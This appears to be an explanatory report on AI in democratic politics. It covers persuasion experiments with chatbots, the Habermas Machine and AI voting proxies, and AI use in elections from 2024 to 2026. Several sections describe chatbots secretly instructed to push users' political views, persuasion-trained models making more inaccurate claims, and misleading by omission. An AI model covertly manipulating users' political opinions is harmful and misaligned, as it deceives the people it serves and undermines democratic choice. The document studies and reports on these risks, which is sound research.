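Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot over about eight minutes. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

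According to the summary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the conversations moved people's preference between the candidates by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The pro-Harris chatbot also raised the share of people who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections. In Canada, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share intending to vote for Mark Carney by 5.0 points. It raised the share for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points when the chatbot could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was instructed not to. In Poland, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to back him than people who talked to one supporting his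 opponent. Because the two chatbots argued for opposing candidates, each may have moved people by less than 9.5 points. Effects were also large on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few people probably had firm opinions. Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, which may be why they were so hard to persuade.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and checked whether the people whose preferences had changed the most right after the conversation were still the furthest from where they started. On this measure, about a third of the change in candidate preference remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view. But this method tracks individuals and doesn't compare the two randomised groups. In a comparison of the groups, the remaining effect on candidate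 preference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The pro-Harris group was still 3.0 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, while the effect on voting for Trump had disappeared.

An AI system with web access scored the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one, and Lin and colleagues found similar gaps when they tried twelve other models. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots for right-wing candidates also scored lower, but only by about 3 and 6 points. The system's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a separate set of news articles. However, it also marked messages down for being one-sided, so the American gap is not simply a count of false statements. For example, it gave zero to a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's openness, though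 both were mostly opinion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these experiments tested what makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the model's size, its instructions, the information it had about the user, and its post-training, which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

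| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models only | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Post-training for persuasion used a second model, trained on earlier conversations, to predict how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be. The chatbot then sent the one rated highest. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government would therefore struggle to keep persuasive AI out of its opponents' hands by controlling the biggest models.

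Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

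Making more checkable claims did the most to help chatbots change minds, but the claims became less reliable. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 points, and 16.0% of its claims were inaccurate.

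False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. A chatbot that has to make 22 claims in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones. The finding is somewhat hopeful, because it suggests an honest campaign wouldn't necessarily lose to a dishonest one. But a developer that trained a chatbot only to persuade could make it less truthful without meaning to.

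The volume of text also explains how AI beats skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, yet the AI still moved people 4.6 points more. Coaching based on the AI's replies didn't close the gap. When the researchers slowed the AI to about 50 words every minute and a half, roughly the debaters' pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI might therefore have no advantage in a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

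### Conversations and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in a study of seven models and 19,145 participants. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. A conversation raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers adapted the 5.9 figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page.

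Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok generally the least. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Whether facts make an AI more persuasive may therefore depend on the model, and findings from 2024 models may not hold for those of 2026.

The comparison with chatbots makes advertising look worse than it should. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot. More importantly, advertisements have much larger effects in surveys than in real campaigns. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one point. Changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion on tuition fees, but a gap this wide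 should make us suspicious of the large effects that chatbots achieve in surveys too.

### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when people aren't asked to talk about politics. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, much like commercial ones, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026.

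The covert group of 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two of argument, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

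Basic income was deliberately chosen as an issue on which people would be easy to persuade. Few Americans have strong feelings about it, and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. AI companies also have an obvious interest in the policy, so one of them might realistically promote it.

The researchers measured the results in standard deviations (SD), which compare a change in opinion with how much opinions normally vary. An effect of 0.2 SD is usually called small and 0.8 large. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 SD, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

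One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations. Other issues would have been harder still, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

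But rarity explains only part of the result. The secret instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If each of those people had moved as far as someone in an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

The covert messages were also weak. They totaled 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they interrupted users who were trying to do something else. Repetition didn't seem to help. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further.

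Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. The effect was larger, at 0.099 SD, among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, but this isn't a clean comparison because their own behaviour put them in that group. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, a chatbot arguing that social media is good for mental health moved opinion by 0.17 SD, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine.

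Velez and colleagues planned another survey to see how long the basic income effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we can only guess from other studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the basic income effects faded at the same rate, the open conversation would still have an effect of 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, about four times the covert effect on the day the trial ended.

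The covert group was also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much influence, and would risk losing customers. I think the first conclusion is sound for the method they tested, but the second is less certain. The covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they were paid to hold ten conversations a week, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have left.

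### Could this decide an election?

The effect on a whole electorate depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation, how much their views shift, and whether the conversations all favour the same side. Suppose that 8% of adults each have one open conversation, all favouring the same side, and that this raises support among them by 21 points. If they vote at the same rate as everyone else, support across the electorate rises by 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 points.

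| Assumptions | Share of adults reached | Average effect on those reached | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar policy, every conversation on one side | 8% | 21 points | 1.7 points |
| Unfamiliar policy, three-quarters on one side and a quarter on the other | 8% | 10.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Harris against Trump, every conversation for Harris | 8% | 2.1 points | 0.17 points |
| Covert persuasion on an unfamiliar policy through every chatbot | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

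For an election between well-known candidates, 1.7 points is an upper bound at this level of reach. The 21-point effect was on a policy that most people had barely considered, and the effect on support for Harris was only a tenth as large. Rival companies' chatbots would probably not all favour the same candidate. Many people who ask a chatbot about an election want to know where to vote or what a measure says, and don't want a ten-minute debate. Those who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged voters, who are usually the hardest to persuade. Part of the effect will also have worn off by polling day unless the conversation takes place just before it.

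The limit would rise if more people had such conversations, or if each person had several. The last row of the table shows why a weak effect can matter if it reaches enough people. That row assumes that half of all adults use chatbots that all carry the same secret instructions, which would require competitors to conspire or a government that could give them all orders.

When votes move directly from one side to the other, the gap changes by twice as much, so a shift of 1.7 points can reverse a lead of up to 3.4 points. A shift of that size would have fallen just short of reversing the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%. It could have reversed Poland's 2025 presidential election, where Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 1.8 points. Even a shift of 0.17 points could have reversed the 2020 presidential result in Georgia, which Joe Biden won by 0.24 points, though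 many other things, such as the weather, could also have changed a result that close.

This arithmetic leaves out turnout. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting a person's preferred American candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points, mostly among people who weren't already certain to vote. In experiments with real petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who did not. The instruction to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A campaign might therefore gain more from using a chatbot to urge its supporters to act than from using it to persuade opponents. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition on a screen, so a 20-point effect on signatures may not carry over to turnout.

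### What nobody has tested

The eight-week trial covered one topic, basic income. A company could instead give its chatbot a general political slant, which would come up in far more conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that this would also give outsiders more chances to detect it. They found no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect was building up, but eight weeks is too short to tell us much about the effect on someone who consults the same assistant from the age of 12.

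Trust could matter over such a period. After the first four weeks, users rated their trust in the chatbot at only 3.4 out of 5. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted it and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, though the difference could easily be due to chance. An assistant that had handled a user's tax return and helped them through a divorce might have much more influence.

Most users in the trial stayed with the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, which was well behind the best available. A stronger model might find more opportunities to persuade and use them more smoothly. The researchers also relied entirely on written instructions, and the experiments in Britain suggest that a company could make a model more persuasive through post-training.

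The biggest gap concerns what a chatbot leaves out. David Rand, a senior author of both the three-country study and the British one, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." A voter who asks about a candidate's health plan, for example, might get an accurate account of its costs with no mention of whom it would cover. Because the voter asked, the chatbot doesn't need to wait for an opening or change the subject, and it makes no odd remark for the voter to notice.

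The pilot on social media came closest to testing this. The chatbot had instructions to steer web searches towards favourable evidence and to avoid mentioning harms. But it also argued its case openly, so we can't tell how much the choice of sources contributed. Eight weeks after the pilot ended, users were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, even though most of their other answers had drifted back. This result deserves a proper follow-up, because if beliefs about the evidence outlast opinions, selecting the evidence could influence people for longer than open argument does.

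### Protections

A short warning helps people resist a chatbot that openly tries to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers and others can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. All participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit, and the warnings didn't detectably reduce general trust in AI.

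The "about half" figure depends on how much weight each topic gets. When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points, the warnings removed 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. People also read the warning just before the conversation. A notice that a user saw once, when signing up two years earlier, would probably do much less.

Suspicion of political bias has a similar effect, and reduces persuasion more clearly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream economists on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This reduced persuasion by 28%,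 and the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the warning also wrote more and argued harder.

In this case the chatbot had instructions to be truthful, and people's suspicion made it less effective at correcting their mistakes. A politician who disliked what accurate chatbots told voters could protect false beliefs in the same way, by calling the chatbots biased often enough. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their more neutral warning has this drawback. It may well, since it doesn't help people tell a good argument from a bad one.

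Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeatedly send chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This would work better than warnings against covert persuasion, because a company can hide its instructions to a chatbot, but users have to see the answers. An auditor could quite easily notice if a chatbot suddenly started promoting basic income. Omissions would be harder to detect, because the auditor would need to know what a fair answer should include, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about that too.

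## Controlled experiments: AI that helps citizens deliberate or speaks for them

Besides the persuasive chatbots in those experiments, researchers have built AI systems that look for a position most of a group can accept, or that speak for someone who is absent. Either kind could strengthen explicit alignment, because governments learn very little about what citizens want from a vote every few years. There is fairly good evidence that AI can help small groups find common ground, but much less that it can take people's place.

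### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known of these systems, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The participants never talk to each other, only to the machine, which acts like a mediator shuttling between separate rooms.

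A discussion of one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes and usually involves five people:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A drafting model reads all the opinions and writes many possible group statements.
3. A prediction model estimates how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person wrote.
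4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings. The counting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the most successful drafts themselves and write private critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

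The simulated election increased people's approval more than any other part of the system did, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay by several of the machine's developers. The results therefore depend on how accurately the model predicts each person's views. If it mispredicts the views of people who write in non-standard English, for example, those views will count for less, and the people affected may never find out.

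### Human mediators and divided groups

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups still chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. That margin is modest, the mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

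The critiques gave minority opinions more weight. People on the less popular side made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of the group on the smaller side from the share on the larger one. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. Since one person joining the majority adds 40 points, that equals one person changing sides in every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups converged about as much in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so having a mediator seems to be what matters, whether human or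 AI. The AI mediator's main advantage is that it takes seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

Most participants came from an online recruitment site, but Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. After deliberation, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. However, the assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on something false.

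Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may work against the free discussion Habermas had in mind. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. AI can also improve a conversation without seeking agreement. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and those who accepted them had better conversations.

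The Habermas Machine's developers have tested it on groups of up to five. In their later essay, they suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine merging the tables' statements in stages. They warn that seeking approval from so many might produce short, bland statements, and that it is hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes invented ones. Recruiting a fair cross-section could also be difficult. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans that found people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI.

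### The case for AI proxies

An AI proxy learns a person's views and then advises, negotiates or votes for them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue for such proxies in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say we elect representatives largely because we can't all take part in every decision, and that elections give those representatives only crude signals of what voters want. A ballot measure is an even cruder signal. A popular idea can fail because of its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again.

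An AI proxy that could predict its owner's views could assess hundreds of proposals and consult the owner only when its prediction was uncertain. Schneier and Sanders imagine, much more speculatively, millions of proxies debating and voting in an enormous legislature. They think this could make politics more equal, since poorer people vote less often, and could give a voice to children, animals and future generations. Nobody could check with future generations whether a proxy represented them accurately. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that none of this works if proxies get their owners' views wrong, favour the company that built them or get hacked.

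### How well models predict people

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested six models on choices that 267 Brazilians made between policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. The models trained on half of the participants and predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than simply assuming that people prefer their own side's policies. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for non-graduates. These models are now old, and they had very little information about each person.

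Giving a model more information about a person can add little to its accuracy in predicting their answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. On a scale where identical answers score 100%, the twins scored 75%. Random answers scored 63%, a model given no information about the person scored 73%, and one given only demographic facts scored 75%.

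The correlation between people and their twins averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match in who scores higher or lower. It was lower on political questions, and switching to newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro didn't help. Using twins to estimate a group's average answer was about as accurate as asking ten real people.

Proxies that negotiate may also give way on points their owners would have fought for. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) simulated 341 people with 12 openly available models and showed each simulated person what others believed. In 11 of the models, the simulated people moved towards the others' views more readily than the real people had.

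Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They propose judging a proxy by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the real person, and conclude that it is feasible to train models to meet this standard. The standard is sensible because a proxy can make mistakes that don't affect the outcome. But millions of mistakes could change the outcome if most of them favour the same side.

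### A worked example: miscast votes

Suppose that 52% of voters prefer A, 48% prefer B, and everyone votes by proxy.

| Votes that proxies miscast | Share of all votes miscast | A's share of the vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52% | A |
| 20% of A's and 20% of B's | 20% | 51.2% | A |
| 20% of A's and 10% of B's | 15.2% | 46.4% | B |

If proxies miscast 20% of each side's votes, A keeps 41.6 of its 52 points and gains 9.6 of B's 48, so it still wins with 51.2. If they miscast 20% of A's votes but only 10% of B's, A gains only 4.8 points and loses with 46.4, even though the proxies make fewer mistakes overall.

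If AI proxies miscast the same share of A's and B's votes, A's lead shrinks but reverses only when that share exceeds half. Unequal error rates can easily reverse a close result. For example, if A leads 52% to 48% and proxies miscast 20% of A's votes, B wins whenever they miscast less than 17.5% of B's.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found large biases of this kind when two models simulated voters in three elections. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but their estimates of vote shares within some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. If accuracy within such a group was also 85% and there were two candidates, a 10-point error means that about 12.5 of every 100 votes were wrongly predicted for one candidate and 2.5 for the other.

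Many proxies may run on the same model, so their errors can be correlated in this way. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to the answers the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more willing than those people to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfortable with algorithms that make hiring decisions.

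A model's own habits could therefore affect a whole country's vote. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote as themselves in 48 Swiss referendums. When asked in German, Grok voted no in 94% of them and Mistral in 83%, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time. If proxies had these habits, a country could find it very hard to change any law, and proxies could cast opposite votes for two citizens who had the same views but spoke different languages.

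Ordinary elections are also biased, because some groups vote less than others, so AI proxies don't need to be perfect to be an improvement. The effect of their errors also depends on the voting system. *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that fair ways of combining votes are resilient to AI's biases in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. When there are many projects to fund, an error may change only a few of the winners, but it can change the whole result of a yes-or-no referendum.

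### A public trial of proxies

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents discuss policy while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions that the notes seem to cover. Opinions that agents wrote from these notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. This comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

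Schneier and Sanders expect owners to correct a proxy that gets something wrong. On Habermolt, users could edit anything their agent had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked at what their agent had written.

### Could direct democracy now work at scale?

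The essay *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale* proposes that citizens write down what they care about in their own words. Language models would combine millions of these texts within an hour. The result would guide legislation and give the public a standard for judging politicians. Reading that much text is no longer a serious obstacle. One commenter objected that people know what is hurting them but often not how to fix it. Another suggested choosing legislators by lot, which needs no AI. The results from the digital twins favour selection by lot, because if thousands of twins are only as informative as ten people, a few hundred randomly chosen citizens with time to study an issue would represent the public much better.

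In the Habermas Machine experiments, the researchers set the agenda by generating questions with a language model and then vetting them. Participants who were asked about prisons could not say they would rather discuss rents. Letting people write freely solves this problem, but it gives power to whoever instructs the model that summarises their texts, because those instructions affect what the summary leaves out. Participants could also cheat by writing contributions designed to manipulate the AI and push the group's statement their way, an attack that Gudiño-Rosero simulates.

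**Forming views.** Schneier and Sanders worry that people will lose the habit of democracy, because people form political views through education and argument, and an AI can't simply discover them. People might start to believe their proxy's account of what they think. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said that their views had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions. Someone who sends a proxy misses most of this chance to reconsider. Low and colleagues say that reading the results might still change users' minds, but that their platform can't show whether it does.

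**Secret ballots and verification.** A proxy that only gives advice leaves the secret ballot intact, because its owner still votes in private. A proxy that votes for her is a bigger problem, because it needs a detailed record of her politics, which a hacker, an employer or the government might obtain. She also needs to check how it voted, but a receipt that proves this to her would also prove it to someone who had paid for her vote or threatened her. Cryptographers have designed systems that let voters confirm that their ballot was counted without revealing its contents to others, but these systems can't establish that a proxy chose what its owner would have chosen.

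Statements that please everyone can be too vague for a government to act on. A government could claim to have followed such a statement whatever it did. Low and colleagues asked two AI judges to rate how easily a policymaker could use the statements that won on Habermolt, and the judges gave average scores of 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 2.9 and 3.9, but the judges disagreed about whether these statements still represented the participants.

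Even a clear result may have no effect if politicians are free to ignore it. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the law changed after about two-thirds of voters agreed in a binding referendum the following year. In Iceland in 2012, about two-thirds of voters backed a new draft constitution written by a council of citizens with comments from the public, but the referendum was only advisory and parliament didn't adopt the draft. Better summaries of public opinion wouldn't have helped, because parliament already knew what voters wanted.

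## Observed elections: campaigns and chatbots from 2024 to 2026

Volunteers in an experiment read what researchers show them, whereas a real campaign must compete with its opponents for the attention of people who are busy with other things. Elections since 2024 show how campaigns chose to use AI and how well chatbots served the voters who consulted them.

### Deepfakes in 2024

Experts expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). They warned of a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos). They seemed to be right in January 2024, when thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid for it, and the Federal Communications Commission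 later fined him $6 million.

Deceptive AI-generated content did not flood the 2024 elections. At the end of that year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known cases of AI-generated political content from elections around the world. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. In the other half, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made something equally misleading without AI at little cost. Their collection would not include a convincing fake that circulated only in private messages.

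Romania had a much more serious crisis that year, but AI probably played a small part in it. In December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right outsider Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won with 23% of the vote. Intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, and influencers who took money for posts without labelling them as political. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court mentioned AI in its ruling, but the published evidence was mainly about coordinated accounts and hidden money, which campaigns used long before language models existed. TikTok's recommendation algorithm did spread the posts, as it does other content on the platform.

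### AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms

By the 2026 US midterms, AI-generated video had become an ordinary campaign expense. An early count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found $80 million in spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Later in October, the group's total reached $137 million for 220 ads (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

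That ratio mostly reflects how little campaigns spent on such advertisements in 2024, at most about $62,000. The $187 million is the cost of showing the advertisements, not making them, and the Wesleyan count includes advertisements that AI only partly produced. The tracking firm AdImpact had projected $10.8 billion in political advertising for the whole election cycle, so AI-generated advertisements accounted for less than 2% of the projected total.

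Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements in Deck's count. Campaigns often showed an opponent beside an unpopular Democrat such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Other campaigns used AI in place of stock footage. One of the more deceptive advertisements showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a monologue he never gave.

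*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. Many of these omissions were probably legal, because disclosure rules vary by state and some states have none.

An AI-generated advertisement changes an election only if it works better than the one the campaign would have shown instead. Since political advertising changes few votes, the direct effect of the AI versions was probably small. But if they did work better, almost all of the benefit went to one party. A fake monologue also misinforms people about what a candidate believes, including those who had already decided how to vote.

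### Campaign chatbots that send text messages

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI agents to text voters, answer them from campaign-approved material, and record what they care about. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some campaigns also instruct it to change voters' minds.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used such a system although he told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI". He wanted more people to feel that his campaign was listening to them. A candidate with few volunteers has good reason to try it, and voters' answers could tell him more about their concerns than a poll he can't afford. This would strengthen explicit alignment if he acted on what he learned.

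Open conversations changed minds in the persuasion experiments, but the participants had agreed to take part. A campaign that texts voters hears back only from those willing to answer a stranger, and many of them may already support the candidate.

### Election spending by the AI industry

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the midterms through political spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The group advocates a single, light set of federal rules on AI in place of differing state laws, and it reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety law.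 Meta set up its own groups to support candidates for state office. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

These early figures leave out the last months of the campaign. Even so, by the end of 2025 Leading the Future had raised two-thirds as much as all campaigns later spent on showing AI-generated advertisements.

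This money could affect policy even if it changes very few votes. A legislator who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising has a reason to keep quiet about AI, whatever her voters want. Other industries have long used the same tactic, and two parts of the AI industry are funding opposite sides. But if AI comes to earn a large share of national income, its owners will have far more to spend at the same time as keeping governments responsive comes to depend more on elections.

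### How accurate were chatbots' answers about voting?

Chatbots answered election questions poorly in early 2024. That January, more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to five models. None of the models gave the correct answer, that Texas bans campaign hats at polling places, when asked about them, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The Associated Press (2024) reported the group's warning that such errors could cause people to lose their vote.

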